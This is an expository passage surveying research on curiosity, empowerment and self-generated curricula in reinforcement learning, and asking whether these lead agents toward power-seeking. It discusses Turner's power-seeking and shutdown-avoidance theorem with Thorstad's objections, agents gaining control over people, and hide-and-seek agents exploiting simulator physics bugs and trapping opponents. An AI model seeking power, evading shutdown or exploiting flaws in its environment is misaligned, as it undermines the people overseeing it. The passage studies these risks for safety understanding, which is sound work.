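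The first agent received its exact position and direction as input and ran for 10,000 steps. When rewarded for information gain, it explored most thoroughly but often died, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. When rewarded for empowerment, it stayed where it started and never died. When rewarded for the sum of the two, it explored most of the grid, avoided uncontrollable areas once it recognized them, and discovered more states per death.

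The second agent, called Dreamer, had to learn its own representation of the world from images, and ran for a million steps. Combining rewards helped it less than it had helped the first agent. Novelty also failed in a new way, because Dreamer's internal representation kept changing as it learned. Familiar places could keep registering as new, and the agent went back and forth among a few of them.

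Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer agents in four kinds of grid, crossing harmful or harmless with predictable or random. They tested the agents on new layouts, this time with extrinsic rewards. Novelty and information gain did best in predictable worlds, and empowerment did better in random ones. In the random but harmless grids, the information-gain agent fixated on walls that moved at random. In theory, it should have stopped gaining information from events it couldn't learn to predict, but its reward didn't reliably distinguish these from learnable ones.

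### When exploration cannot be undone

All these agents could start again after dying. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) is about agents that live only once. Its theorem concerns agents that maximize an ordinary reward, between 0 and 1 at each step, and explore to learn how to do so.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward eventually matches the best achievable from wherever it then is:

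$$V^*(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the agent's history before time $t$, $V^{\pi}$ is the value of its own policy, and $V^*$ is the value of the best policy. An agent stuck in a trap can still meet this standard by doing as well as any agent could there. The theorem also assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum.

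Suppose an asymptotically optimal agent presses a red button nine times and then never again. Imagine a second world that matches the real one until the tenth press, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. Nothing in the agent's history rules this world out. There, the agent would miss much higher rewards by leaving the button alone, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. It must therefore press a tenth time, and the same argument requires an eleventh. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

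If one of those courses of action has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the probability of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is 37% after a thousand attempts and about 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand. With unlimited attempts, destruction is certain. The agent can avoid this only if opportunities for destruction stop recurring, a condition Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated. They argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself, though they accept that "incapacitated" doesn't suit a chess program. A weaker form of optimality, which only has to hold on average over time, leads to nearly the same result.

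The theorem doesn't establish when the destruction will happen, and it doesn't apply to all curious agents. An RND agent whose bonus has faded may never press the button again. But BayesExp and Inq, two asymptotically optimal agents discussed in the paper, explore by seeking information, much like the agent that slid into the lava.

One reply is to give up the guarantee. A Bayes-optimal agent weighs possible worlds by the probability it assigns them, and can decide that further exploration isn't worth it. In the paper's example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the reward never starts. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If it still gives nothing at step 100, the chance that it ever will is about 1%, and trying it again is worth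 at most 0.46.

In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter asked why the paper didn't mainly recommend Bayes-optimality. Cohen answered that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its starting beliefs, and almost any behavior is optimal under some set of them. Another commenter objected that people know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so they needn't test everything. Cohen replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The objection does make the theorem matter less in practice, because an agent that can rule out most strange worlds has far fewer actions to test.

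Cohen prefers to have someone trustworthy do the exploring. The paper's agent, Mentee, is more likely to hand control to a mentor the more information it expects to gain. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance of handing over falls to zero. The researchers tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with permanent traps, using a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over on about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's guarantee covers only exploration, so it could still destroy itself by acting on a mistaken belief while pursuing reward.

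Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in the worst case, an agent with a mentor must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often while its total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, shrinks toward zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must also earn high rewards.

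In these designs, unfamiliarity is a reason to ask for help. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a driving system with a similar change. A large prediction error, which would have earned the Mario agent a reward, makes a safety intervention more likely.

### What tips the balance

An agent that repeatedly jumps over a skull has to be good at both approaching danger and surviving it, so seeking novelty can favor both skills. Which one dominates depends on the environment, including what happens after death. If death returns the agent to familiar rooms, curiosity discourages dying. If every new life began on a fresh map, the agent would lose little novelty by dying and might even gain some. Agents trained in either setting learn how a restart affects their access to novelty, which is little evidence of how they would treat permanent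 destruction.

The location of the remaining novelty also matters. Bosses that guard new levels give a novelty-seeking agent a reason to fight, while ice beside lava makes its curiosity about the ice deadly. A danger may stay novel for a long time if the agent can survive it, but only with difficulty. If the danger always kills at once, the agent finds little new by returning to it, at least when every death looks the same.

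The balance can also shift during training while the environment stays the same. The jump in the earlier example was worth 13.2. An agent that expected 14 from safe exploration would not jump, but it would once safe places became familiar and the expected value of exploring them fell to 10. The skull-jumping likewise appeared after the agents had collected the points they could reliably get, so someone who observed them only early in training could miss it.

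## Seeking control over the environment

A novelty-seeking agent goes toward whatever it can't yet predict. An agent can instead seek situations where its actions have many reliable effects. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed this kind of control, which they named empowerment, as a goal that could suit any animal or robot. They had noticed that people strive for money, that high-ranking chimpanzees have more choice of mates, and that good Othello players seek positions with more available moves. All of these leave more choices open later. They advise anyone who doesn't know what to do to choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control".

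### Counting what an agent could do

Klyubin and colleagues treat the world as a communication channel. The agent "sends" a sequence of actions $A$ and "receives" a sensor reading $S$ some steps later. Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that the reading could carry about the actions:

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions $p(a)$ on the available action sequences. Empowerment therefore measures what the agent could do in a situation, regardless of what it does.

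In a world without noise, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can bring about. A state from which it can reach 8 outcomes has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of empowerment, while a dead end with only one outcome has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits.

When actions have noisy effects, unreliable outcomes add less to empowerment. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, splits mutual information into two parts, $I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$, which are the variety of outcomes and the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action. Suppose a television jumps to one of 100 random channels whichever button the agent presses. The variety and the remaining uncertainty are both 6.6 bits, so the television offers no empowerment. A working remote control for the same 100 channels offers 6.6 bits. The noise that trapped curious agents should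 therefore not attract an agent that seeks empowerment, although the remote control might.

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment on an endless grid where an agent can step to a neighboring cell or stay put. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. An immovable box blocks some paths and slightly lowers the empowerment of an agent nearby. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because ending up in the same cell with the box in a different place counts as a different outcome. But if the agent's sensors don't detect where the box is, pushing it adds nothing. A dead agent has zero empowerment, since all actions then have the same effect.

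*Empowerment* (2005), a companion paper by the same three researchers, describes how an agent can gain empowerment either by moving to a better place or by improving its own sensors and actuators. For a software agent, a better actuator might be a new tool or a login, so the second route could lead directly to power-relevant skills.

### Estimating empowerment from skills

Calculating empowerment exactly is impractical in a large world. Crafter has 17 actions, so there are about two trillion possible sequences of just ten steps. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates empowerment by having the agent learn skills and checking how easily a classifier can tell them apart. The system trains two policies, which I'll call the skill policy and the positioning policy.

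1. An episode starts, and the positioning policy acts for 100 steps.
2. The system draws a random code and hands control to the skill policy, which keeps that code for the rest of the episode (up to 900 steps in Crafter). Different codes should produce different behavior.
3. A classifier compares the state at the handover with later states and estimates which code the skill policy was using. The skill policy earns more reward the easier its code is to identify, so it learns behaviors with recognizably different results.
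4. The system averages the expected reward over eight random codes. This average estimates the empowerment of the state, and it tends to be too low because the agent may not have learned everything it could do there.
5. The positioning policy receives the estimate as its own reward, so it learns to reach states from which the agent can do many different things.

Suppose there were only eight codes, all equally likely. The reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the classifier gives the right code and the $\tfrac18$ it would give by chance. If the classifier is certain of the right code, the reward is $\log_2(1 / \tfrac18) = 3$ bits, and if it gives the right code a probability of one half, the reward is 2 bits. At a dead end the classifier can only guess, so the reward is 0. The real system draws its codes from a continuous range, but the reward works the same way.

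Ji and colleagues describe the positioning policy as building up empowerment and the skills as using it. In one Crafter episode, the positioning policy had the agent collect wood, build a crafting table and make a wooden sword. From there, different skills had the agent make a pickaxe, collect stone, build a furnace, plant a sapling, sleep or defeat an enemy.

### What the agents did in Crafter

The agents unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode, although they received no points for them. The best earlier intrinsic method unlocked about 5.5, a figure Ji and colleagues took from another paper. Their own average comes from five training runs, each tested in 128 new worlds. The comparison is less certain because the paper gives the length of training as one billion steps in its main text but two billion in its list of settings.

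There is less evidence for particular behaviors. The agents gathered materials such as wood and saplings, and made tools at a crafting table. They built "houses" out of plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night, and they dodged or killed zombies and skeletons. Ji and colleagues illustrate each of these behaviors with one training run. For building, they add selected episodes from the other four runs, which show that all five agents built something at least once. They report the total number of achievements but not a success rate for each, so readers can't compare how reliably the agents made swords and pickaxes, as they can with Hafner's figures. They also don't report how the agents divided their time, which readers would need to know to measure drift.

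An agent trained only to stay alive learned survival skills but not the more complex crafting, so a drive to survive doesn't explain why the main agents made tools. For the first 30% of the main version's training, the skill policy's reward leaves out a term that discourages exploration, although the reward doesn't properly estimate empowerment without it. Agents trained without the term throughout unlocked more than 9 achievements, and agents trained with it from the start unlocked far fewer than the main version. Some of the behavior therefore probably comes from the extra exploration and not from seeking empowerment. This doubt applies especially to the house-building, which appeared early in training.

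### Which variables count

The results in *Scaling Empowered Agents* depend on which changes the classifier can detect, just as the pushable box mattered only to an agent that could sense it.

| Setting | What counts | Where the positioning policy goes | What the skills do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ant with a ball | All 42 variables, including the ant's joints and position | The center of the arena | Spread out across the arena |
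| Simulated ant with a ball | The ball's position | The ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| Robot gripper with three cubes | The cubes' positions | Behind the cubes | Knock them in different directions |
| Crafter | The inventory | Toward materials and tools | Mine, craft and build |

When the objective counts the ant's own position, the center of the arena is a good place to be, because the ant can move in any direction from there without hitting a wall. If only the ball's position counts, the ant can't change anything that counts until it reaches the ball. The ant's policies receive the full state in both versions, so missing information about its body doesn't explain the difference.

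In Crafter, Ji and colleagues measured empowerment only over the inventory because they didn't want the agent to gain it by precisely controlling its health, hunger and thirst. The agent might have learned to injure itself, for example, since losing health on purpose is a distinguishable skill. The precaution is sensible, but it makes the gathering much less surprising, because an agent that can't change what it is carrying has zero empowerment under this measure, however freely it can walk around. Swords count because they are inventory items. Building the houses also changes the inventory, because placing a table uses up wood and planting uses up a sapling.

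Killing a zombie adds nothing to the inventory. The agent more likely fights because it can't collect or craft anything once it's dead, so fighting helps it keep its control over the inventory. One could test whether empowerment leads to gathering more generally by training the same agent with empowerment measured only over its position on the map. If it still stockpiled wood, the choice of variables wouldn't explain the gathering.

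A poor choice of variables can also reward useless control. When all 42 of the ant's variables counted, one version of the classifier learned to recognize tiny movements, so the agent scored well even though its positioning policy barely moved the ant. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves that, in continuous worlds, empowerment can grow without limit while the skills behind it become almost interchangeable for later tasks. A robot finger that can stop at any of 1,024 points a hair's breadth apart has 10 bits of empowerment, even if none of those points lets it press a switch. A rising empowerment score is therefore weak evidence of growing power unless one also knows what the agent controls.

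### Whether curiosity leads to power-seeking

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that curiosity can lead an agent to seek power even when power brings no extra reward. Their argument concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses unlimited computing power to consider every computable world and pick the best plan. A variant, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its own actions instead of searching all possible plans.

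They first argue that AIXI's way of planning already includes a drive to reduce uncertainty, which they identify with curiosity. They then define a learned approximation to empowerment, which in simplified form is

$$E_{\text{var}} = E - \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i).$$

The sum measures how far the agent's current policy $\zeta$ is from the optimal policy $\pi^*$ over the coming steps. As Self-AIXI learns, this gap shrinks to zero and $E_{\text{var}}$ rises to $E$. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an optimal agent maximizes empowerment. In their example, an agent chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, one where it has many possible actions and one where it has few. An agent that maximized only that reward might be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment would choose the region where it has more control. They add that the concern about seeking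 control applies even to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

The weak step in the argument is from closing the gap to seeking power. Suppose a locked room offers 3 bits of empowerment and the agent's gap is 1 bit. Learning raises $E_{\text{var}}$ from 2 to 3, but the agent is still in the locked room, and nothing in this step makes it move to a corridor that offers 6 bits. The agent in the two-region example goes where it has more control, but only because the example assumes that it seeks empowerment. The paper reports no experiments and states that it relies on idealized assumptions.

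Curiosity and control are still related. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* that learning an accurate causal model of the world necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that gaining empowerment improves the model. Someone who discovers that a stick moves whatever it touches can later use one to fetch an object out of reach. "Necessarily" seems too strong, because learning that the moon causes the tides gives nobody control over them. The two drives can also lead to different behavior. In the lava-and-ice grid of Mantiuk and colleagues, the agent that sought information kept dying, while the one that sought empowerment stayed where it started. Curiosity should produce power-relevant skills mainly where an agent can act on what it learns, or where it needs control to keep exploring, as when the Atari agents had to stay alive.

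### Why most goals favor keeping options open

An agent may also seek power because power helps with its goals, with no intrinsic drive toward control. The theorem of Turner and colleagues is about this possibility. Written out, their power score for a state $s$ is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big],$$

where $V_R^*$ is the best expected total under reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_R$ averages over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Empowerment counts distinguishable outcomes, while this measure asks how well the agent could do across a range of goals.

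In a simple example, an agent at a fork in a path can go left to place A or right to a choice between B and C, and it stays wherever it ends up. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three places in six ways. A gets the 3 in two of them, so going right is best in the other four. In general, swapping the rewards of A and B in any arrangement where left is best makes right best. Each arrangement that favors left is therefore paired with a different one that favors right, so left can't be best in more arrangements than right. The same reasoning works whenever the options on one side include a relabeled copy of the options on the other.

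The theorem assumes a finite, fully observable world, an agent that acts optimally, and branches that the agent can enter only at the fork. It also gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight. Exact copies are rare in messy environments, so Turner and colleagues prove another version for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. This version compares only the places or cycles where an agent could end up, and shutdown is one such place. If the agent could instead settle in any of nine others, and all ten have different rewards, shutdown is best in a tenth of the arrangements.

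More power isn't always better, even for an optimal agent. In one of the paper's examples, a path with access to three endings has a power score of 3/4, and a path with access to only two of them has a score of 2/3. But the path with more power is best for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

Turner and colleagues also consider agents that haven't yet learned how their world works. In a world with five possible endings and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. Once it knows how to reach three of the endings, its power is 3/4, and once it knows how to reach all five, 5/6. Its power grows even though the world stays the same, so a learning agent could start to favor a place it used to ignore once it learns what it can do there. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a dissertation that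 includes the theorem, extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

### What the theorem leaves open

Thorstad doubts that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree just because it is useful. A common argument holds that people will soon deploy misaligned agents, and that such agents would go that far. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be minor, as in a system that values green tea slightly too highly. The argument works only if these agents hardly mind disempowering people, or value some other goal so much that it outweighs everything else. Known training failures, such as an agent that put a bucket over its head so that it would see no unwatered tomatoes, don't come close to showing that agents will be like this.

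Thorstad then raises three objections to using the theorem to fill the gap.

The theorem supports a claim about avoiding shutdown, but people fear that agents will take power from them. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but only as a conjecture. An agent can keep its options open without taking everything. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even remove options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Even an agent that wants to save whales seeks power in the theorem's sense, because it wants to be in a good position to save them.

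In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. In the earlier example, shutdown was best in one arrangement out of ten. If 90 dream states replace it, Dreamland is best in 90 out of 99. If the counting argument is sound, engineers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would treat all the dream states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do, including in the shutdown example.

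The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers gives a possible set of values, but that doesn't mean Thorstad could easily have ended up with them. Likewise, training doesn't assign values at random. Turner and colleagues concede part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify good rewards and that their own results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

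These objections are weaker for an agent that draws its own practice goals, since it practices whatever those goals have in common, such as gathering wood in Crafter. But Dreamland has a counterpart here too. Adding 90 harmless goals that need no wood to Crafter's 22 achievements would lower the share of goals that require wood from 64% to 12.5%.

### Control over objects and control over people

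In the formula for empowerment, influence over a person counts the same way as influence over a box. If someone reliably carries out any of eight requests, and the agent can perceive the results, that person can add up to 3 bits to the agent's empowerment. The agent could gain those bits by being helpful and trusted, or by making threats.

Telling these apart requires measuring the person's control as well. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calculates a person's empowerment while holding a robot's policy fixed. Suppose a robot operates a four-floor elevator. If it goes wherever the passenger asks, the passenger has 2 bits of control over where they end up. If it ignores the passenger and always goes to the top, the passenger has 0 bits. The robot could have chosen any floor in both cases, so its own empowerment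 is the same. With two passengers, what one can achieve depends on what the other requests, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents.

Turner and colleagues cite game experiments in which agents that minimized a human player's empowerment became adversarial, while agents that maximized it became helpful. Turner and colleagues leave open whether, when and why agents that seek power for themselves tend to disempower others. Ji and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because their agents controlled balls, cubes and inventory items, and the only opponents were creatures that follow the game's rules.

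The agents' behavior toward zombies suggests a limit to what designers can achieve by choosing the variables. The measure didn't include control over zombies, but the agents learned to kill them, probably because zombies threatened the control it did include. Leaving people out of the measure would likewise remove any direct reward for controlling them, but an agent could still learn to control someone who interfered with its control over the things that were included.

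## Evolving environments and competing agents

The agents described so far chose what to do in worlds their designers had laid out. A training system can also change the world, by generating new obstacle courses or mazes as the learner improves, or by training the learner against opponents that are also learning. In the main experiments below, the training process determines which tasks come up, but the designers still define success through extrinsic rewards for walking forward, reaching a goal or winning a game.

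### Courses that grow with their walkers

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses that the system generated as training went on. Each walker has motors at its hips and knees, and sensors that measure the ground ahead. It earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

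POET starts with flat ground and an untrained walker. It builds up a population of 20 courses, each with its own walker, by repeating these steps:

1. Once a walker scores at least 200, the system can copy its course and change the copy at random, for instance by making the stumps higher or the gaps wider.
2. The parent course's walker tries the new course. The system discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy).
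3. The system ranks the remaining courses by novelty, meaning how far their settings are, on average, from those of the five most similar courses it has used. The most novel get priority, although one passage in the paper has the lowest-scoring courses going in first, which would add a push toward difficulty.
4. Every walker trains on its own course.
5. From time to time, the system tries each walker on the other courses, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

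When the population is full, the oldest courses make room for new ones.

The courses had stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. One walker learned to cross flat ground without fully standing up. In round 400, the system copied the walker and its course, and added small stumps to the new course. The copied walker kept tripping over them but eventually learned to stand and jump. In round 1,175, it replaced the crouching walker on the flat course, where its upright gait went on to score 349. Without the transfer, the crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training and never learned to walk upright.

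Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. The best of five attempts scored 13.6 on high stumps, 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground, 24.0 on oversized stairs and 19.2 on a mixture of gaps and stumps. These walkers learned to move forward and freeze in front of an obstacle, because falling lowered their score more than stopping did. One lowered a foot into a gap and balanced there until time ran out.

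A stronger comparison method raised the obstacles step by step toward a target course. The researchers called a course extremely challenging if its highest stumps, widest gaps and roughness were at least 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times those in a standard hard version of the task. The step-by-step method often solved courses that met one of these conditions, but fell well short on courses that met two or three. Its computation budget matched what POET had spent on the target course and its ancestors, excluding the rest of POET's population. Without transfer, POET solved no extremely challenging courses.

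Every course gets the same amount of training per round, so a type of course's share of the population is also its share of practice. The population shifted toward harder terrain even though the walkers' reward stayed the same.

### What Enhanced POET changed

The original system could measure novelty only by the obstacle settings its designers had listed. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) instead measures it by how walkers rank on each course. A walker that holds one leg up wastes energy on flat ground and ranks last there, but the same gait may rank first among tall stumps. The system converts the ranks on each course into numbers from −0.5 to 0.5 and takes the Euclidean distance between two courses' sets of numbers. With three walkers, two courses that rank them in opposite orders are $\sqrt{1^2 + 0^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.41$ apart, while courses that rank them in the same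 order are at distance 0, even if their terrain looks very different.

A small neural network now generated the terrain by assigning a height to each point, so the ground could take almost any shape. Transfer also became stricter, requiring a visiting agent to beat the best of the resident's last five scores both before and after the training step.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the system kept producing new challenges by counting the courses that it later solved and that were neither too easy nor too hard for the full set of walkers so far. The count leveled off after about 20,000 rounds with the original POET, but was still rising after 60,000 with the enhanced version. They attribute the plateau to the original's limited set of obstacles, and expect even the enhanced version to level off eventually, when no new terrain remains that a walker could physically cross. Parker-Holder (2022),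 in *Towards Truly Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning*, similarly expects a system that evolves its own curriculum to plateau once its agent can solve every task in the space that people specified.

### Choosing environments by regret

POET's limits of 50 and 300 had to suit one kind of walker and one scoring system. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced such limits with a comparison between two learners. In their method, PAIRED, one network builds a maze and two agents try to reach the goal. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train, while the antagonist is on the builder's side. The builder's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, which is how much better it could have done:

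$$\text{regret} \approx U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist}),$$

where $U$ is an agent's score. Here are four mazes with made-up scores, where reaching the goal faster earns more:

| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open floor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Short detour | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long winding route | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The builder gains nothing from an impossible maze and does best with the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve but the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns short detours, the builder has to find a harder maze. If all three networks reach a point where none can improve, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. If the scores also clearly separate success from failure, and some policy can solve every solvable maze, then the protagonist can solve them all too.

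On two difficult mazes designed by people, PAIRED's agents succeeded in only 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against a builder that was itself trained just to make them fail succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

Later systems often dropped the second agent. Prioritized Level Replay stores random environments with high estimated regret and returns to them. ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), also makes small edits to the stored environments, much as POET does, but trains one generalist agent on all of them. *SPADE* (2026) generates environments as executable programs, guided by a form of regret.

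### Where estimates of regret mislead

The best possible score in a new environment is usually unknown, so these systems have to estimate regret. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) reports that in a car-racing experiment, PAIRED often settled on simple tracks that happened to favor the antagonist. The antagonist's lead on these tracks came from a quirk of the two agents and gave the protagonist little to learn.

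Regret can also be real but impossible to reduce, as *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) discusses. Suppose a prize lies behind one of two identical doors and the agent may open only one. The best policy for that layout always picks the right door and scores 1. An agent that can't see the prize averages 0.5 however long it practices, so its regret stays at 0.5. A system that chose tasks by regret could keep returning to the doors, much as curious agents kept returning to the noisy television.

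Other estimates miss skills an agent could learn. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) added a key and a locked door to random grid mazes. In most mazes the agent could walk around the door, but in a few it needed the key. One common estimate takes the agent's best score so far in a maze and subtracts the score the agent predicts for itself. If the agent has never opened the door, its best score in a maze that needs the key is 0, and with a prediction of 0.1 that maze gets $0 - 0.1 = -0.1$. A maze with a way around the door, a best score of 0.9 and a prediction of 0.7 gets 0.2, so the agent practices that maze again, although it has far more to gain from learning to use the key.

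Agents trained by Prioritized Level Replay with this estimate or another standard one performed extremely poorly on test mazes that required the key. Mead and colleagues proposed looking for attempts that turned out worse than the agent had predicted during the attempt. A high prediction followed by a low score suggests that a better result was possible. Prioritized Level Replay did much better with the new estimate, and a builder that generated the maze while the agent explored it did better still. But even the new estimate scores any maze the agent has never solved as zero, to avoid wasting practice on impossible ones.

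An alternative to regret is to score each maze by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. This favors mazes the agent solves half the time, but it also did poorly with the key. *PACE* (2026) argues that PAIRED tends to err in the opposite direction, choosing environments too hard for the agent's current stage.

Using a key is a power-relevant skill in these mazes because it opens more of the map. A flawed estimate reduced practice of that skill, and a more accurate one would increase it, even though the system assigns no value to access. The engineers were only trying to make the curriculum more challenging.

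### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), agents play hide-and-seek, and the difficulty comes from the opposing team. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. They can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each game. After that, each hider gets 1 point per time step if the whole team is out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, while the seekers get the opposite. Agents also lose points for leaving the arena, but no part of their reward depends on using the objects.

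The teams went through six stages:

| Games played | Team | New behavior |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build forts from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use ramps to jump into the forts |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
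| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the locked ramps to end the contest, but the seekers could still ride boxes, or "surf". The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker that gripped the box beneath it moved the box as well. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote that it "did not know" the environment supported some of the strategies. The technology site Packt Hub lists other exploits that OpenAI reported. Hiders used flaws in the contact physics to remove ramps from the arena, and seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Before the researchers penalized leaving the arena, a hider would in rare cases take a box and run away with it endlessly.

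The reward stayed the same throughout training. Locking up ramps became useful only once seekers had learned to climb them, so the drift came from the opponents, not from an intrinsic reward. Baker and colleagues tracked the drift by recording how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. These measurements come closer to showing what the agents practiced than success rates do.

Removing the walls from the environment cut the number of stages from six to four. With no walls and only one agent per team, hiders never progressed beyond running away while using boxes as movable shields.

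In a variant of the game, hiders learned to control their opponents more directly. Seekers scored by eating food pellets, and hiders lost points when seekers ate them. While the seekers were still frozen, two hiders pushed them into a corner and a third fetched a box to wall them in. The hiders also learned to use two boxes so that the seekers couldn't escape. The researchers had hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food.

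### Harder ground and locked ramps

POET could drift only toward harder terrain because it could vary only terrain. Its walkers had nothing to gather and nobody to shut out. Standing up was modestly power-relevant, since it helped on both flat and stumpy ground, and about half of the rounds of transfer attempts produced a better walker for the course. But POET can't show whether a system that invents its own tasks would favor seizing or guarding things. If its designers had added locked gates to the possible mutations, the difficulty filter would have treated gates the same way as stumps.

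In hide-and-seek, hiders took options away from seekers by locking objects such as ramps. Thorstad argued that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't establish this kind of power-seeking. But the game rewarded it, because one team's loss was always the other's gain, and the designers had let each team lock objects so the other couldn't move them. If both teams had scored by reaching high places together, locking the ramps away would have hurt everyone.

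The forts served more than one goal. When Baker and colleagues gave hiders extra points for eating food while hidden, the hiders built forts around the food and locked the ramps away as before. The skills carried over less well to new tasks. The researchers reset the final layer of the trained networks and trained them on five tests. Hide-and-seek experience helped on three, including one that involved placing boxes on marked spots. But on a test that involved building a shelter around a cylinder, agents with hide-and-seek experience learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch. On the tests that involved moving objects, agents taken from the running-and-chasing stage did about as well as those from later stages. An agent can therefore spend much of one game barricading without learning to build barricades in general.

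The researchers also trained agents in the same kind of world to seek novelty instead of winning. These agents moved boxes the most when the novelty measure covered only the boxes' positions, and much less when it covered everything the agents could observe. But the distance a box moves doesn't show whether an agent built a barricade with it or pushed it around at random. A better test of whether self-chosen practice leads agents to seize objects would put several agents that choose their own goals in this arena, give them no score for winning, and count how often they locked objects that another agent was trying to use.

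## Language models that propose or rank the next task

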